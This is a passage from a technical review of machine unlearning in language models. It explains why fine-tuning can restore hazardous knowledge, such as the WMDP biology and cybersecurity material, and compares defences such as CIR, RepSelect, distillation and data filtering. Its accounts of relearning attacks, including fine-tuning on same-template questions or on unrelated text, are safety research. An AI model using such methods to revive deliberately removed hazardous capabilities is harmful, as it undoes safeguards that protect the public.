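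The theory behind SAM covers only tiny changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues set ρ, the length of the change over all 7 billion weights together, to 0.01, or about 0.0000001 per weight on average. Fine-tuning moves a model much further, so SAM must work because it also makes the loss flatter at larger distances. Fan and colleagues' plots of the loss around the unlearned models do look much flatter, but the plots follow two random directions, and the loss may still be steep in the direction that relearning takes. Increasing ρ to 0.1 interfered with unlearning, while reducing it to 0.001 gave little protection.

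These results support part of the geometric picture, since they suggest that small changes to the weights undo the forgetting that ordinary NPO produces in a language model. They do not show that distance from the original weights matters, because the method is not designed to increase it. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to a different cause, that it updates three layers while fine-tuning can change the whole model.

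### Forgetting is uneven along the path

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) interpolated between the weights of original and unlearned language models and evaluated the models along the line. Performance on the forget set changed very differently from performance on the retain set. For much of the path the model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only after the weights had moved past a threshold.

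On MUSE, the model stopped reciting passages word for word before it lost the ability to answer questions about them. Cheng and Amiri call this pattern "suppress first, unlearn later".

A threshold would help to explain quick relearning. Fine-tuning would only have to bring the model back across the threshold, not all the way to the original, and that is a short distance if unlearning stops soon after crossing it. The distance past the threshold would then predict the speed of relearning better than the total distance from the original. This is an inference from their measurements, which were taken along a straight line that fine-tuning need not follow. The results of Fan and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. On the straight line back, the ability to answer questions should return before recitation does, but Fan's group found that relearning on the forget set restored recitation more than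 knowledge. Fine-tuning on the passages themselves would naturally favour recitation.

Cheng and Amiri also looked for linear connections between unlearned models and retrained ones. Most unlearned models had no smooth connection to the retrained model in forgetting scores, even when the two were about equally capable on other data. NPO was the exception. An unlearned model that behaves like the retrained model is therefore not usually in the same region of weight space.

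They also used connectivity to build more durable models. They unlearned the same original model in two different ways, found a curve of good models between the two results, and averaged the weights of three models from the curve with those of the two endpoints. On WMDP, the averaged model scored 21.5 per cent on the forget set, compared with 24.1 for ordinary NPO and 63.7 for the original. It also kept its forgetting much better than the NPO model when the researchers fine-tuned both on general Wikipedia text. They attribute this to a flatter loss, in line with Fan and colleagues, who got some protection from averaging weights during training.

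Models that are close in weight space can still behave differently. Along one smooth curve between two RMU models, scores for forgetting and general knowledge barely changed, while the privacy leakage score swung between about −100 and +100, where 0 is ideal.

### How far the image results carry over

The largest weakness of this view is that its central evidence comes from small image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues chose these so that they could compare against a retrained model, and their result for these classifiers is hard to dispute. The weights kept traces of the forgotten pictures, and fine-tuning on other pictures revived them. The claim that distance explains this is less secure, because the team ran each experiment only once and the twelve methods differ in much more than how far they move the weights.

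The results also varied with the model and the data. On ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights, the ranking of the methods changed. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Weight Dist Reg became susceptible to relearning there and blame settings carried over from the smaller model, though a few lines later they list the same method among the most robust. On Imagenette, which has higher-resolution pictures, SCRUB had hardly forgotten anything. Its forget accuracy was 85.7 per cent after unlearning and 93.4 after fine-tuning on the retain set, while the retrained model went from 67.5 to 63.5. Weight Dist Reg started almost as high as SCRUB, at 84.4, and fell to 73.9. These results still favour the methods that move the weights, but they don't show the earlier jump from 50 to 100 per cent.

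Forgetting a picture is also a different task from forgetting a subject. The classifier had to memorise each of the 500 atypical aeroplanes separately, and the developer has a complete list of them. Hazardous biology is spread over an unknown number of documents, and a model can infer some of it from the rest. Adding noise and moving the weights further from the original may work well for destroying isolated memories but not for removing knowledge that many weights and texts support.

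Weight Distortion is also harder to apply to a large language model. It works because training on the retain set repairs the damage from the added noise. For CIFAR-10 the retain set is the other 49,500 images, but for a large language model it is nearly all of the pretraining data. A developer who added comparable noise and then trained on a small sample of that data would probably get a model that had lost much of its general ability, while training on all of it would be close to retraining.

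The language-model experiments described here separately support parts of the view, namely that the weight changes are small enough for rounding to erase, that the loss is sharp around the unlearned weights, and that forgetting begins only past a threshold. None of them varied only the weight distance and then measured relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a large distance can falsely suggest robustness when the edits hit weights that the retain set needs, and that robust edits can leave the weights close to the original. A clearer test would give an unlearned model entirely new weights without changing its behaviour, as distillation does by training a fresh model to copy its outputs.

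## The view that the edits lie where any fine-tuning reaches

The third explanation concerns the direction of the edit more than its size. A language model processes almost every text with many of the same internal features, such as those for grammar, sentence form and broad topic. If unlearning works mainly by disturbing these shared features, training on other text will repair them, because the model needs them for that text too, and the suppressed knowledge will return as a side effect.

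This third view shares some mathematics with the distance view. In the bowl example, the curvature h set how quickly fine-tuning undid an edit. The third view adds an account of which directions are steep and why unlearning tends to move along them.

### Training moves only what its data activate

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a weight matrix W to give an output z = W·a. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, then the gradient for the weights on a single token is

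    gradient of W = g · aᵀ,   so the entry in row i and column j is g_i · a_j

If the j-th input is zero on every token of the fine-tuning data, the gradient for column j is always zero, so fine-tuning can change that column only through weight decay. In the key-value reading of the MLP, the same is true of a value vector whose coefficient is zero on every token.

The same reasoning applies to any direction u of length 1 in the input space. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W·u, the layer's response to u, by −η(a·u)g. Training on text whose activations have no component along u therefore does not change that response.

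Suppose that unlearning has added an edit D to the weights, and that fine-tuning trains the layer to give its original outputs again. This is a fair approximation if the original model already handled the fine-tuning text well. The loss is then half the average of ‖D·a‖². If u is a principal direction of the fine-tuning activations, and s² is their average squared component along u, each step gives

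    (D·u after the step) = (1 − η·s²) · (D·u before the step)

This is the same bowl as before, with s² in place of h. Fine-tuning quickly removes edits along directions that its data activate strongly, and leaves edits along seldom-activated directions almost unchanged.

The gradient of the unlearning loss has the same form, so unlearning mostly changes how the layer responds to directions that the forget text activates strongly. A sentence about a virus activates features for English, declarative sentences and biology, and only a small part of the activation is specific to the fact it states. Most of the edit therefore falls on directions that other text also activates.

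The argument may also explain why weight decay made forgetting last longer in the image classifiers. If weight decay removes a layer's response to directions that the retain set barely activates, later training on the retain set can do little to rebuild it.

### Change and recovery along each direction

Xiao and colleagues measured where unlearning and relearning move the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the MLP outputs in all 32 layers for every token of the WMDP cybersecurity forget set. Principal component analysis of these outputs gave 4,096 directions per layer, ordered by variance. The first few, the dominant components, held the overwhelming majority of the variance, and the rest, the minor components, formed a long tail.

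They unlearned the model with gradient ascent, fine-tuned it again, and compared the activations at the same tokens. With h_o, h_u and h_r for the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and v_k for the k-th component, they computed

    change ratio_k   = |(h_u − h_o) · v_k| / (sum over all components j of |(h_u − h_o) · v_j|)
    recovery ratio_k = ((h_u − h_r) · v_k) / ((h_u − h_o) · v_k)

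The change ratio is the share of an activation's total movement during unlearning that lies along one component. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the movement along that component that relearning reverses. If unlearning moves an activation 10 units along a component and relearning moves it back 9, the recovery ratio is 0.9.

Unlearning changed the activations mostly along the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes far more completely than it reversed those along minor components, with recovery ratios often above 90 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO and RMU, with forget sets cut to as little as a quarter of their size, and when training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small added matrix.

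The change ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. An edit that shrank every activation by a tenth would produce the same pattern, because the largest components would move furthest. Xiao and colleagues' own theory predicts that the typical movement along a component is proportional to its standard deviation. Unlearning may therefore disturb the minor components just as much as the major ones, relative to how much each normally varies.

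The recovery ratio matters more, but it is also flawed. Unlearning hardly changes the minor components, so their ratios divide one small number by another and are probably noisy. The activations also came from the whole forget set, and the fine-tuning data came from four-fifths of its questions. High recovery on this set is therefore less surprising than it would be on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

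### The recovery formula

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the recovery ratio:

    recovery = 1 − exp(−c · s² · T)

Here s² is the variance of the activations along the component, T is the number of relearning steps (not the fact set T of the earlier test), and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. The formula has the same form as the decay in the linear layer, where a fraction of about exp(−η·s²·T) of the edit remains after T steps.

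Suppose c·s² is 0.1 for a dominant component. After 30 steps of fine-tuning, recovery is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 per cent. For a minor component with a variance 100 times smaller, the exponent is −0.03, so recovery is only about 3 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take 3,000 steps. A short round of fine-tuning could therefore undo nearly all of the unlearning along the dominant components and almost none of it along the minor ones.

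The derivation assumes that activations change in proportion to the change in weights, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks and reasonable only for small edits. It also assumes that a training step on one text moves the activations on every other text by about the same amount. If that were strictly true, unlearning would disturb harmless text as much as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues use this second assumption only to find how recovery scales with variance, and argue that the scaling still holds under moderate departures from it.

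They also assume that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget data. This is reasonable when both come from the same benchmark, but less certain when the relearning data are school maths or film reviews. The derivation uses plain gradient steps of constant size, whereas AdamW should narrow the gap between strongly and weakly activated directions.

The formula implies that minor components would recover eventually. Xiao and colleagues give a separate reason why they might not, based on how well the gradients of different examples agree. For a batch of B examples, the ratio of signal to noise along a component is about

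    square root of (B · ρ / (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. With 16 examples and ρ = 0.9, the ratio is 12, so the examples push together. With ρ = 0.01 it is 0.4, and their pushes mostly cancel. If minor components hold details peculiar to single examples, training on other facts gives no consistent signal for rebuilding them. But Xiao and colleagues assume values of ρ near 1 for dominant components and near 0 for minor ones, and do not measure them.

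### Why forgetting Paris disturbs Madrid

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) had already argued that unlearning damages general features. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could forget the fact, forget what "capital" means, or stop expecting a name after "is", and the unlearning loss rewards all of these equally.

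They computed the weight update that would unlearn this sentence in Llama-3.2-1B and measured its cosine similarity to the updates for other sentences. The update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a similarity of 84 per cent. Translations of the original sentence about France scored 54 per cent in German, 16 per cent in Russian and 4 per cent in Portuguese. So the update was more similar to the one for a different fact in similar wording than to those for the same fact in other languages. English sentences on unrelated subjects, such as the composition of salt, scored around 10 per cent or less.

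They also looked for a link between such damage and relearning. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded each model's accuracy on WMDP questions when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent, then continued unlearning. Later fine-tuning usually restored the accuracy lost after that threshold, but never raised it above the level recorded there. This would help explain the high recovery rates found by Deeb and Roger, who allowed far more damage to performance on the retain set.

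However, Sondej and Yang found by trial and error that 0.1 per cent was the highest threshold at which the pattern held in their runs. The figure may not hold for another model or retain set.

The retain loss can reverse unlearning while it is still under way. In one run with Circuit Breakers, the forget accuracy fell and then abruptly rose again, because training on the retain set had undone the earlier unlearning. The third view predicts this if the forget and retain losses act on the same directions with opposite signs.

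Sondej and Yang's remedy, CIR, filters the incoming activations a and the output gradients g, the two factors of each MLP layer's weight gradient. It uses the forget text to find the mean and main principal components of each factor, with 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients. It subtracts these common parts and multiplies what is left to form the update. They combined CIR with a loss called MLP breaking, which trains each MLP's output on forget text to have no component along its original output.

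Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduced accuracy, measured after relearning, by 80 times as much as the best baseline on the biology questions and 30 times as much on the cybersecurity ones. These multiples are so large partly because the baselines had almost no effect. With the same 0.1 per cent limit on damage to general text, no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they raised the baselines' limit to 3 per cent.

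### Testing the remedy

Xiao and colleagues independently tested CIR alongside their own remedy, minor component unlearning, which removes the mean and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts only on the minor components. The table gives results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. Accuracy after relearning was measured on questions held out of the fine-tuning.

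| Method | MMLU, unlearned | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | not applicable |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + minor component unlearning | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + minor component unlearning | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + minor component unlearning | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
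| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor component unlearning | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

Without CIR, minor component unlearning barely lowered RMU's accuracy after relearning, from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent. Added to CIR, it lowered that accuracy from 50.5 to 43.3 per cent with RMU and from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent with MLP breaking. It had a larger effect without CIR on the historical dates, lowering RMU's relearned accuracy from 64.3 to 54.9 per cent, but CIR alone lowered it to 37.4 per cent.

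The linear-layer argument may explain this. The weight gradient is g·aᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output and a is the input activation. Changing the loss changes g, but a is still the full activation, dominated by shared features, so the edit still falls on input directions that any similar text activates. CIR filters both g and a. Xiao and colleagues show that in a simplified linear layer, an edit decays during relearning at a rate proportional to the input variance along one direction times the output-gradient variance along another. If CIR restricted the edit to directions where each variance is ten times smaller, the edit would decay 100 times more slowly.

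The gains in the table are hard to compare because the starting points differ. MLP breaking with CIR, for instance, starts from 20.2 per cent without minor component unlearning and from 25.9 with it. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared models with nearly equal forget accuracy and similar damage to performance on general text. Adding minor component unlearning still lowered accuracy after relearning, from 38.9 to 32.6 per cent on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 on biology.

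A further control tested whether removing any group of directions would have the same effect. Xiao and colleagues removed the 32 dominant directions, 32 less dominant ones, or 32 random ones. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning was 31.6 per cent with the dominant directions removed, 36.9 per cent with the less dominant ones removed, and 37.6 per cent with the random ones removed. The last two are about the same as the 37.2 per cent from removing nothing. This is the best evidence that the dominant directions themselves matter, because the three versions differed only in which directions were removed.

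But the results for SAM, the flatness method that Fan's group used, weaken the claim that avoiding dominant directions is the best defence. Combined with MLP breaking and CIR, SAM held accuracy after relearning to 28.5 per cent on cybersecurity, better than the 31.6 per cent for minor component unlearning. Minor component unlearning did better on biology and the historical dates, by about five and six points respectively. The steepness of the loss and the choice of directions may both matter, as one would expect from the linear-layer argument, since the strongly activated directions are the steep ones.

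Minor component unlearning can also be sensitive to its settings. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 36.7 per cent with the mean and one component removed, and 24.3 per cent with the mean and three components removed. Leaving the mean in place raised relearned accuracy from 26.4 to 35.4 per cent, which was worse than CIR without minor component unlearning. The mean activation is what the forget texts have most in common, so on this view edits along it should be easy to reverse. But on the cybersecurity questions, leaving the mean in place made no difference.

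### How an edit can change every weight along few directions

An update may change billions of weights and still be simple. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of products g·aᵀ that add up to it. The update for a single token is one such product, so it has rank 1. If the input is a = (1, 2, 1) and the output gradient is g = (2, 1, 3), the product is

    2  4  2
    1  2  1
    3  6  3

The update changes all nine weights, but it can move the output only along g, by an amount that depends on the input x only through a·x. For the input (1, 0, −1), a·x is zero, so the output does not change. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update can change all 16.8 million weights, although 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it.

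An update is low-rank if it needs only a few of these products. It can be dense, changing almost every weight, and still alter the layer's response to only a few directions. Fine-tuning can reverse it by pushing back along those directions, without finding and restoring each weight individually. This will happen quickly if the fine-tuning data strongly activate those directions.

This also explains why protecting individual weights works poorly. Sondej and Yang used the update for "The capital of Italy is Rome" to predict which parts of the Paris update would damage other facts, and removed those parts. Damage to the Madrid fact was 33 per cent as large as the useful effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact when they removed individual weights from the update, and 5 per cent when they removed whole rows and columns. The damage ran along rows and columns in stripes, as the product g·aᵀ implies,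 and the stripes shifted slightly from one fact to the next.

The evidence that unlearning updates are low-rank is partly theoretical. The rank of one gradient step cannot exceed the number of tokens in the batch. Sondej and Yang argue that most tokens have gradients near zero, so a much lower rank gives a good approximation. This applies only to a single step, and the sum of the updates over a whole run could have a high rank. AdamW also divides each weight's step by a different number, which generally raises the rank.

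Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, measured a related quantity, the share of an update that falls along the main directions of the forget data. They took the principal components of the MLP inputs on the WMDP biology forget set, in one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on forget data, 34 per cent of the update's size within the components they analysed fell in the top 50. For four standard unlearning methods, the share was between 33 and 41 per cent. The unlearning and relearning updates were therefore about equally concentrated in the same 50 input directions.

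These shares do not give the rank of either update, and two updates that use the same input directions can still change the outputs in different ways. The fine-tuning data also came from the forget set's domain, so the measurement does not show that fine-tuning on unrelated text would reach the same directions.

Sondej and colleagues' evidence that the top directions are general is mixed. The top 50 accounted for 36.4 per cent of the variance of harmless biology text, and when they converted such directions into words they got general terms like "virus" and "RNA" and very common words like "the". The low-variance directions responded to narrow technical content. But the forget text varied about four times as much as the harmless text along the top directions, and only about 1.3 times as much along the bottom ones. By that comparison, the top directions are more specific to the forget set.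 Harmless text still varies heavily along them, which allows further training to repair them.

RepSelect, their successor to CIR, shrinks the main directions of the weight gradient before applying it, and only about 6 per cent of its update fell in the top 50. That low share is by design, so the relearning results are a better test. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by the same small amount, then fine-tuned for ten epochs on held-out data of the same kind as the forget set. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the standard methods.

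On one of those datasets, which concerned abusive text about animals, the standard methods suppressed the behaviour as well as RepSelect did, but relearning fully reversed their effect. Sondej and colleagues also found that longer unlearning runs caused more forgetting but less resistance to relearning, so the later updates were easier to reverse.

Other studies impose a low rank instead of measuring it. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, attach a LoRA update of rank 16 to every projection matrix:

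    W_new = W_0 + (α/r) · B · A,   with r = 16

Here W_0 is the frozen original matrix, B has r columns, A has r rows, and α/r sets the scale. In a 7-billion-weight model, about 0.2 per cent of the parameters are trainable. The unlearned model performs well on TOFU and MUSE, so a low-rank edit is enough to suppress knowledge in the output. This does not show that unlearning without the low-rank restriction also produces a low-rank edit. With LoRA, disabling the added matrices restores the original model exactly, so nothing has been removed from the original weights.

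*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that low-rank fine-tuning can also be enough to reverse unlearning that updated all of a model's weights. The unlearned models recovered faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This would fit the idea that the reversal needs only a few directions, but the LoRA runs used a learning rate 50 times higher, which may explain the difference.

### Shared sentence form and shared topic

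The experiments with dominant components mostly used fine-tuning data of the same kind as the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a 2026 conference paper, examines what other data must have in common with the forget set to reverse unlearning. Hu and colleagues had shown that text on the same topic could do it, but such text often has a similar form as well. The 2026 paper separates topic from form using TOFU's invented authors.

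They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and had it unlearn ten of them. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set shared the topic of the target questions and contained other questions about the same authors, such as their genre or awards. The other shared the form of the target questions and contained full-name questions about different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

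To measure similarity of form, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another:

    similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer string)

The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the set with the same form and 0.23 for the set with the same topic. A name counted as recovered only if the model wrote the full name exactly.

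After unlearning with gradient ascent (GA), NPO and SCRUB, fine-tuning on the same-form set brought back more names than fine-tuning on the same-topic set, even though only the same-topic set contained the authors' names. After 50 steps of GA, the same-form set restored names within a few updates, while the same-topic set restored none, however long fine-tuning lasted. The retrained reference model recovered no names with either set in up to 47 steps, so the recovered names must have come from traces of the original training.

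In the unlearned model, same-form questions also produced gradients and activations much more similar to those of the target questions than same-topic questions did. In the linear layer, questions with the same wording produce similar inputs a and similar output gradients g, so training on one changes the response to the other. The 84 per cent overlap between the sentences about Paris and Madrid is a similar effect.

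A further measurement suggests what unlearning had suppressed. The researchers divided the tokens of each answer into the template ("The full name of the author is") and the keyword (the name), and computed

    loss ratio = (average loss on template tokens) / (average loss on keyword tokens)

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the stock phrase faster than the name. Unlearning had suppressed the name less, and the name comes back when fine-tuning on other authors restores the phrase.

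If shared form is the weakness, varying the form of the forget set should help. The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the target questions, which lowered their average similarity to the same-form fine-tuning set from 0.45 to 0.22. With gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, the loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps no names returned during relearning. The model also forgot in fewer steps and kept more of its other knowledge. It scored an average of 0.31 on the retain set, against 0.16 with the original wording, though both scores are low.

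These results come mainly from a benchmark that has unusually rigid wording and tests facts the model learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way behave differently from those learned in pretraining.

The researchers also re-examined an earlier benchmark, which had found that fine-tuning on text closer to the unlearned topic restored more of the lost knowledge. The benchmark's text collections differed in size, so models had trained for different numbers of steps. When the researchers used equal steps and counted the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

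The researchers attribute this to form as well, but the edit-based similarities were 0.19 for the Harry Potter text and 0.18 for the filler, scores so low that they may only reflect the letters any two passages share by chance. Filler text can hardly restore question templates, so in that case the recovery probably has another cause, such as the repair of general damage or the small size of the original edit. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that gibberish did not improve accuracy on WMDP after gradient ascent. Shared form therefore strongly influences recovery where the forget set repeats one template, but it does not explain every case in which unrelated text reverses unlearning.

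## Models with the same outputs but different weights

The three explanations all trace fast relearning to the weights that unlearning leaves behind. A simpler explanation may be that current methods don't make a model behave enough like a retrained one. A model unlearned by gradient ascent ends up producing gibberish, whereas a retrained model gives fluent wrong answers. If this difference in behavior caused fast relearning, a better loss would prevent it. Researchers can test this by comparing models that give the same outputs but started from different weights.

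### A pretrained model that imitates a retrained one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used models small enough to retrain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained the original language model, which had 100 million weights, on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and the retrained model on only the English half. In a second setting, with 300 million weights, the original model learned all four arithmetic operations and the retrained model learned only addition and subtraction.

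They then trained the original to imitate the retrained model on both the retain set and the forget set. In this kind of distillation, the imitating model is the student and the other is the teacher. The loss for each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

    KL = sum over possible next tokens of P_teacher · log(P_teacher / P_student)

In both settings, the difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions fell close to zero, so on this data the student behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen any Korean or, in the other setting, any multiplication. Other unlearning methods only approximate this behaviour. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained another student, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to imitate the same teacher.

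Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on forget data for 500 steps. In the language setting, this was about 8 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Korean text left out of the retrained model's training. They repeated the fine-tuning with ten learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery. The student that started from the original model's weights relearned much faster than the other two models. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as its teacher. Since the two students had learned to give the same outputs, the difference in speed must come from their weights.

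This result also weakens one version of the distance view, which attributes fast relearning to the small learning rates used for unlearning. Here the imitation took a full pass through the pretraining data, at a peak learning rate at least as high as in pretraining, and the student still relearned quickly. But Lee and colleagues did not report how far the student's weights had moved, so they may have ended up close to the original weights.

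A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose that

    output = a · b · x

and compare a model with a = 0 and b = 5 to a model with a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both output 0 for every x, so no loss that looks only at outputs can distinguish them. Now fine-tune each to output 1 when x is 1, using half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for a is (output − 1) · b. With a learning rate of 0.04, one step raises a to 0.2 in the model with b = 5, and its output becomes exactly 1. In the model with b = 0.1, the same step raises a to 0.004 and the output to 0.0004.

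### Distilling into a fresh network

A developer who already had a retrained model would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They produced these with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its predictions on forget text evenly over all tokens. They then distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized network of the same size, using the whole pretraining mixture, including the Korean text.

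The new students relearned substantially more slowly than the unlearned models that taught them, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teachers presumably still held the suppressed knowledge, since they relearned it quickly. But the students learned only from the teachers' predictions, and on Korean text those predictions contained almost nothing about Korean.

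How well a student resists relearning depends on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic setting, the MaxEnt teacher got about 80 per cent of the addition and subtraction questions right and 1 per cent of the multiplication and division questions. The RMU teacher got 62 and 7 per cent, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the two models share no starting weights, architecture, or pretraining data. The traits in that study were preferences, not unlearned facts, but the result suggests that a fresh student may still pick up something suppressed in its teacher.

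The contrast between the two students shows that better outputs alone would not stop fast relearning. It does not help to choose among the three explanations, because they all predict slow relearning in a fresh network, which has no stored facts to retrieve, is far from the original weights, and contains no edit that ordinary training could repair.

### Adding noise before distilling

Training a new network costs about as much as pretraining did. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a method between the two extremes, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the weights of the unlearned model and then distils the undamaged version into the damaged one:

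    θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network. α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 the student is a fresh network. With β = 0 the formula only shrinks the weights, which moves them a distance of α times their original norm.

Distillation continued until the student had regained 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or had read the pretraining data once. Lee and colleagues scored robustness from 0, for a model that relearns as fast as the unlearned one, to 1, for a model that relearns as slowly as one trained on filtered data:

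    robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forget set after relearning. They tested α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β at 0.1. Larger values of α gave more robustness and took more compute. In the language setting the trade-off was roughly linear, and α = 0.2 already helped noticeably. In the arithmetic setting there was no meaningful gain until α reached 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the model trained on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute, and only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data needed labels. The size of the noise mattered much less than α.

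This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to varying distance alone, because every student had the same teacher and loss, but the models with a larger α also trained for longer. Shrinking the weights does not itself erase anything, because multiplying them by a constant would restore them. Any knowledge that UNDO destroys must therefore disappear during distillation, which rebuilds only what shows in the teacher's outputs.

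UNDO worked less well on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues applied it with α = 0.25 and no noise, after unlearning the WMDP biology or cybersecurity material with MaxEnt or RMU. Relearning was slower in all four cases, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Damaging the weights more, with a larger α, was impractical because MMLU accuracy after distillation fell from 49 per cent at α = 0.25 to 37 per cent at 0.35 and 25 per cent, the score for guessing, at 0.6. The original model scored 55 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to the amount of distillation data, 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of Gemma's pretraining data. In the small models, recovery from α = 0.6 had taken about 35 per cent of the pretraining data for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic.

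### Models that never read the forget set

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made a similar comparison with much larger models. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents related to the WMDP biology questions. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored some of them.

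Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model knows, since choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side and the evaluator checks which answer it finds most probable. The table gives accuracy before any fine-tuning, in per cent:

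| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options not shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

O'Brien and colleagues also applied Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model, which lowered its biology scores about as much as filtering did, so the unlearned and filtered models looked similar before fine-tuning. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on forget data, more than ten times as much as the unlearned models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid the effect of Circuit Breakers.

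This is a large amount of fine-tuning by the standards of unlearning research, but it is only about 0.06 per cent of the amount of data used to pretrain the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not much in absolute terms.

The filtered models lacked the facts on the subject but could still read and reason about text about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. Unlearning with Circuit Breakers impaired this ability.

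### Whether filtered models lack more than the facts

A filtered model may learn hazardous facts slowly because filtering also removed much of the background needed to learn them, such as vocabulary and basic biology. An unlearned model that still had this background would relearn the facts faster, even if unlearning had erased all of them.

The details of the filter make this plausible. The filter's list included terms as general as "memory B cells", and in a test on a mixture that included web documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, which often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. These documents are very unlikely to have taught the models the right answers, so familiarity with the subject probably helps on the test.

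Several controls limit how much this can explain. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the success with abstracts shows that the filtered models could still handle biological text. They also trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, in case filtering had left the model unfamiliar with the format. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions, so the gap of about 10 points remained.

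Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested the effect of neighbouring subjects more directly. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to forget. One filter removed only the biology articles, and another also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then counted how many tokens of biology text each model had to read before its loss on biology fell to that of a model trained on everything:

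| How the model lost biology | Biology tokens needed to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Removing the neighbouring subjects raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge by only 8 per cent, whereas the gap between RMU and either filter was more than sixfold. Related knowledge from outside biology therefore explains little of the gap.

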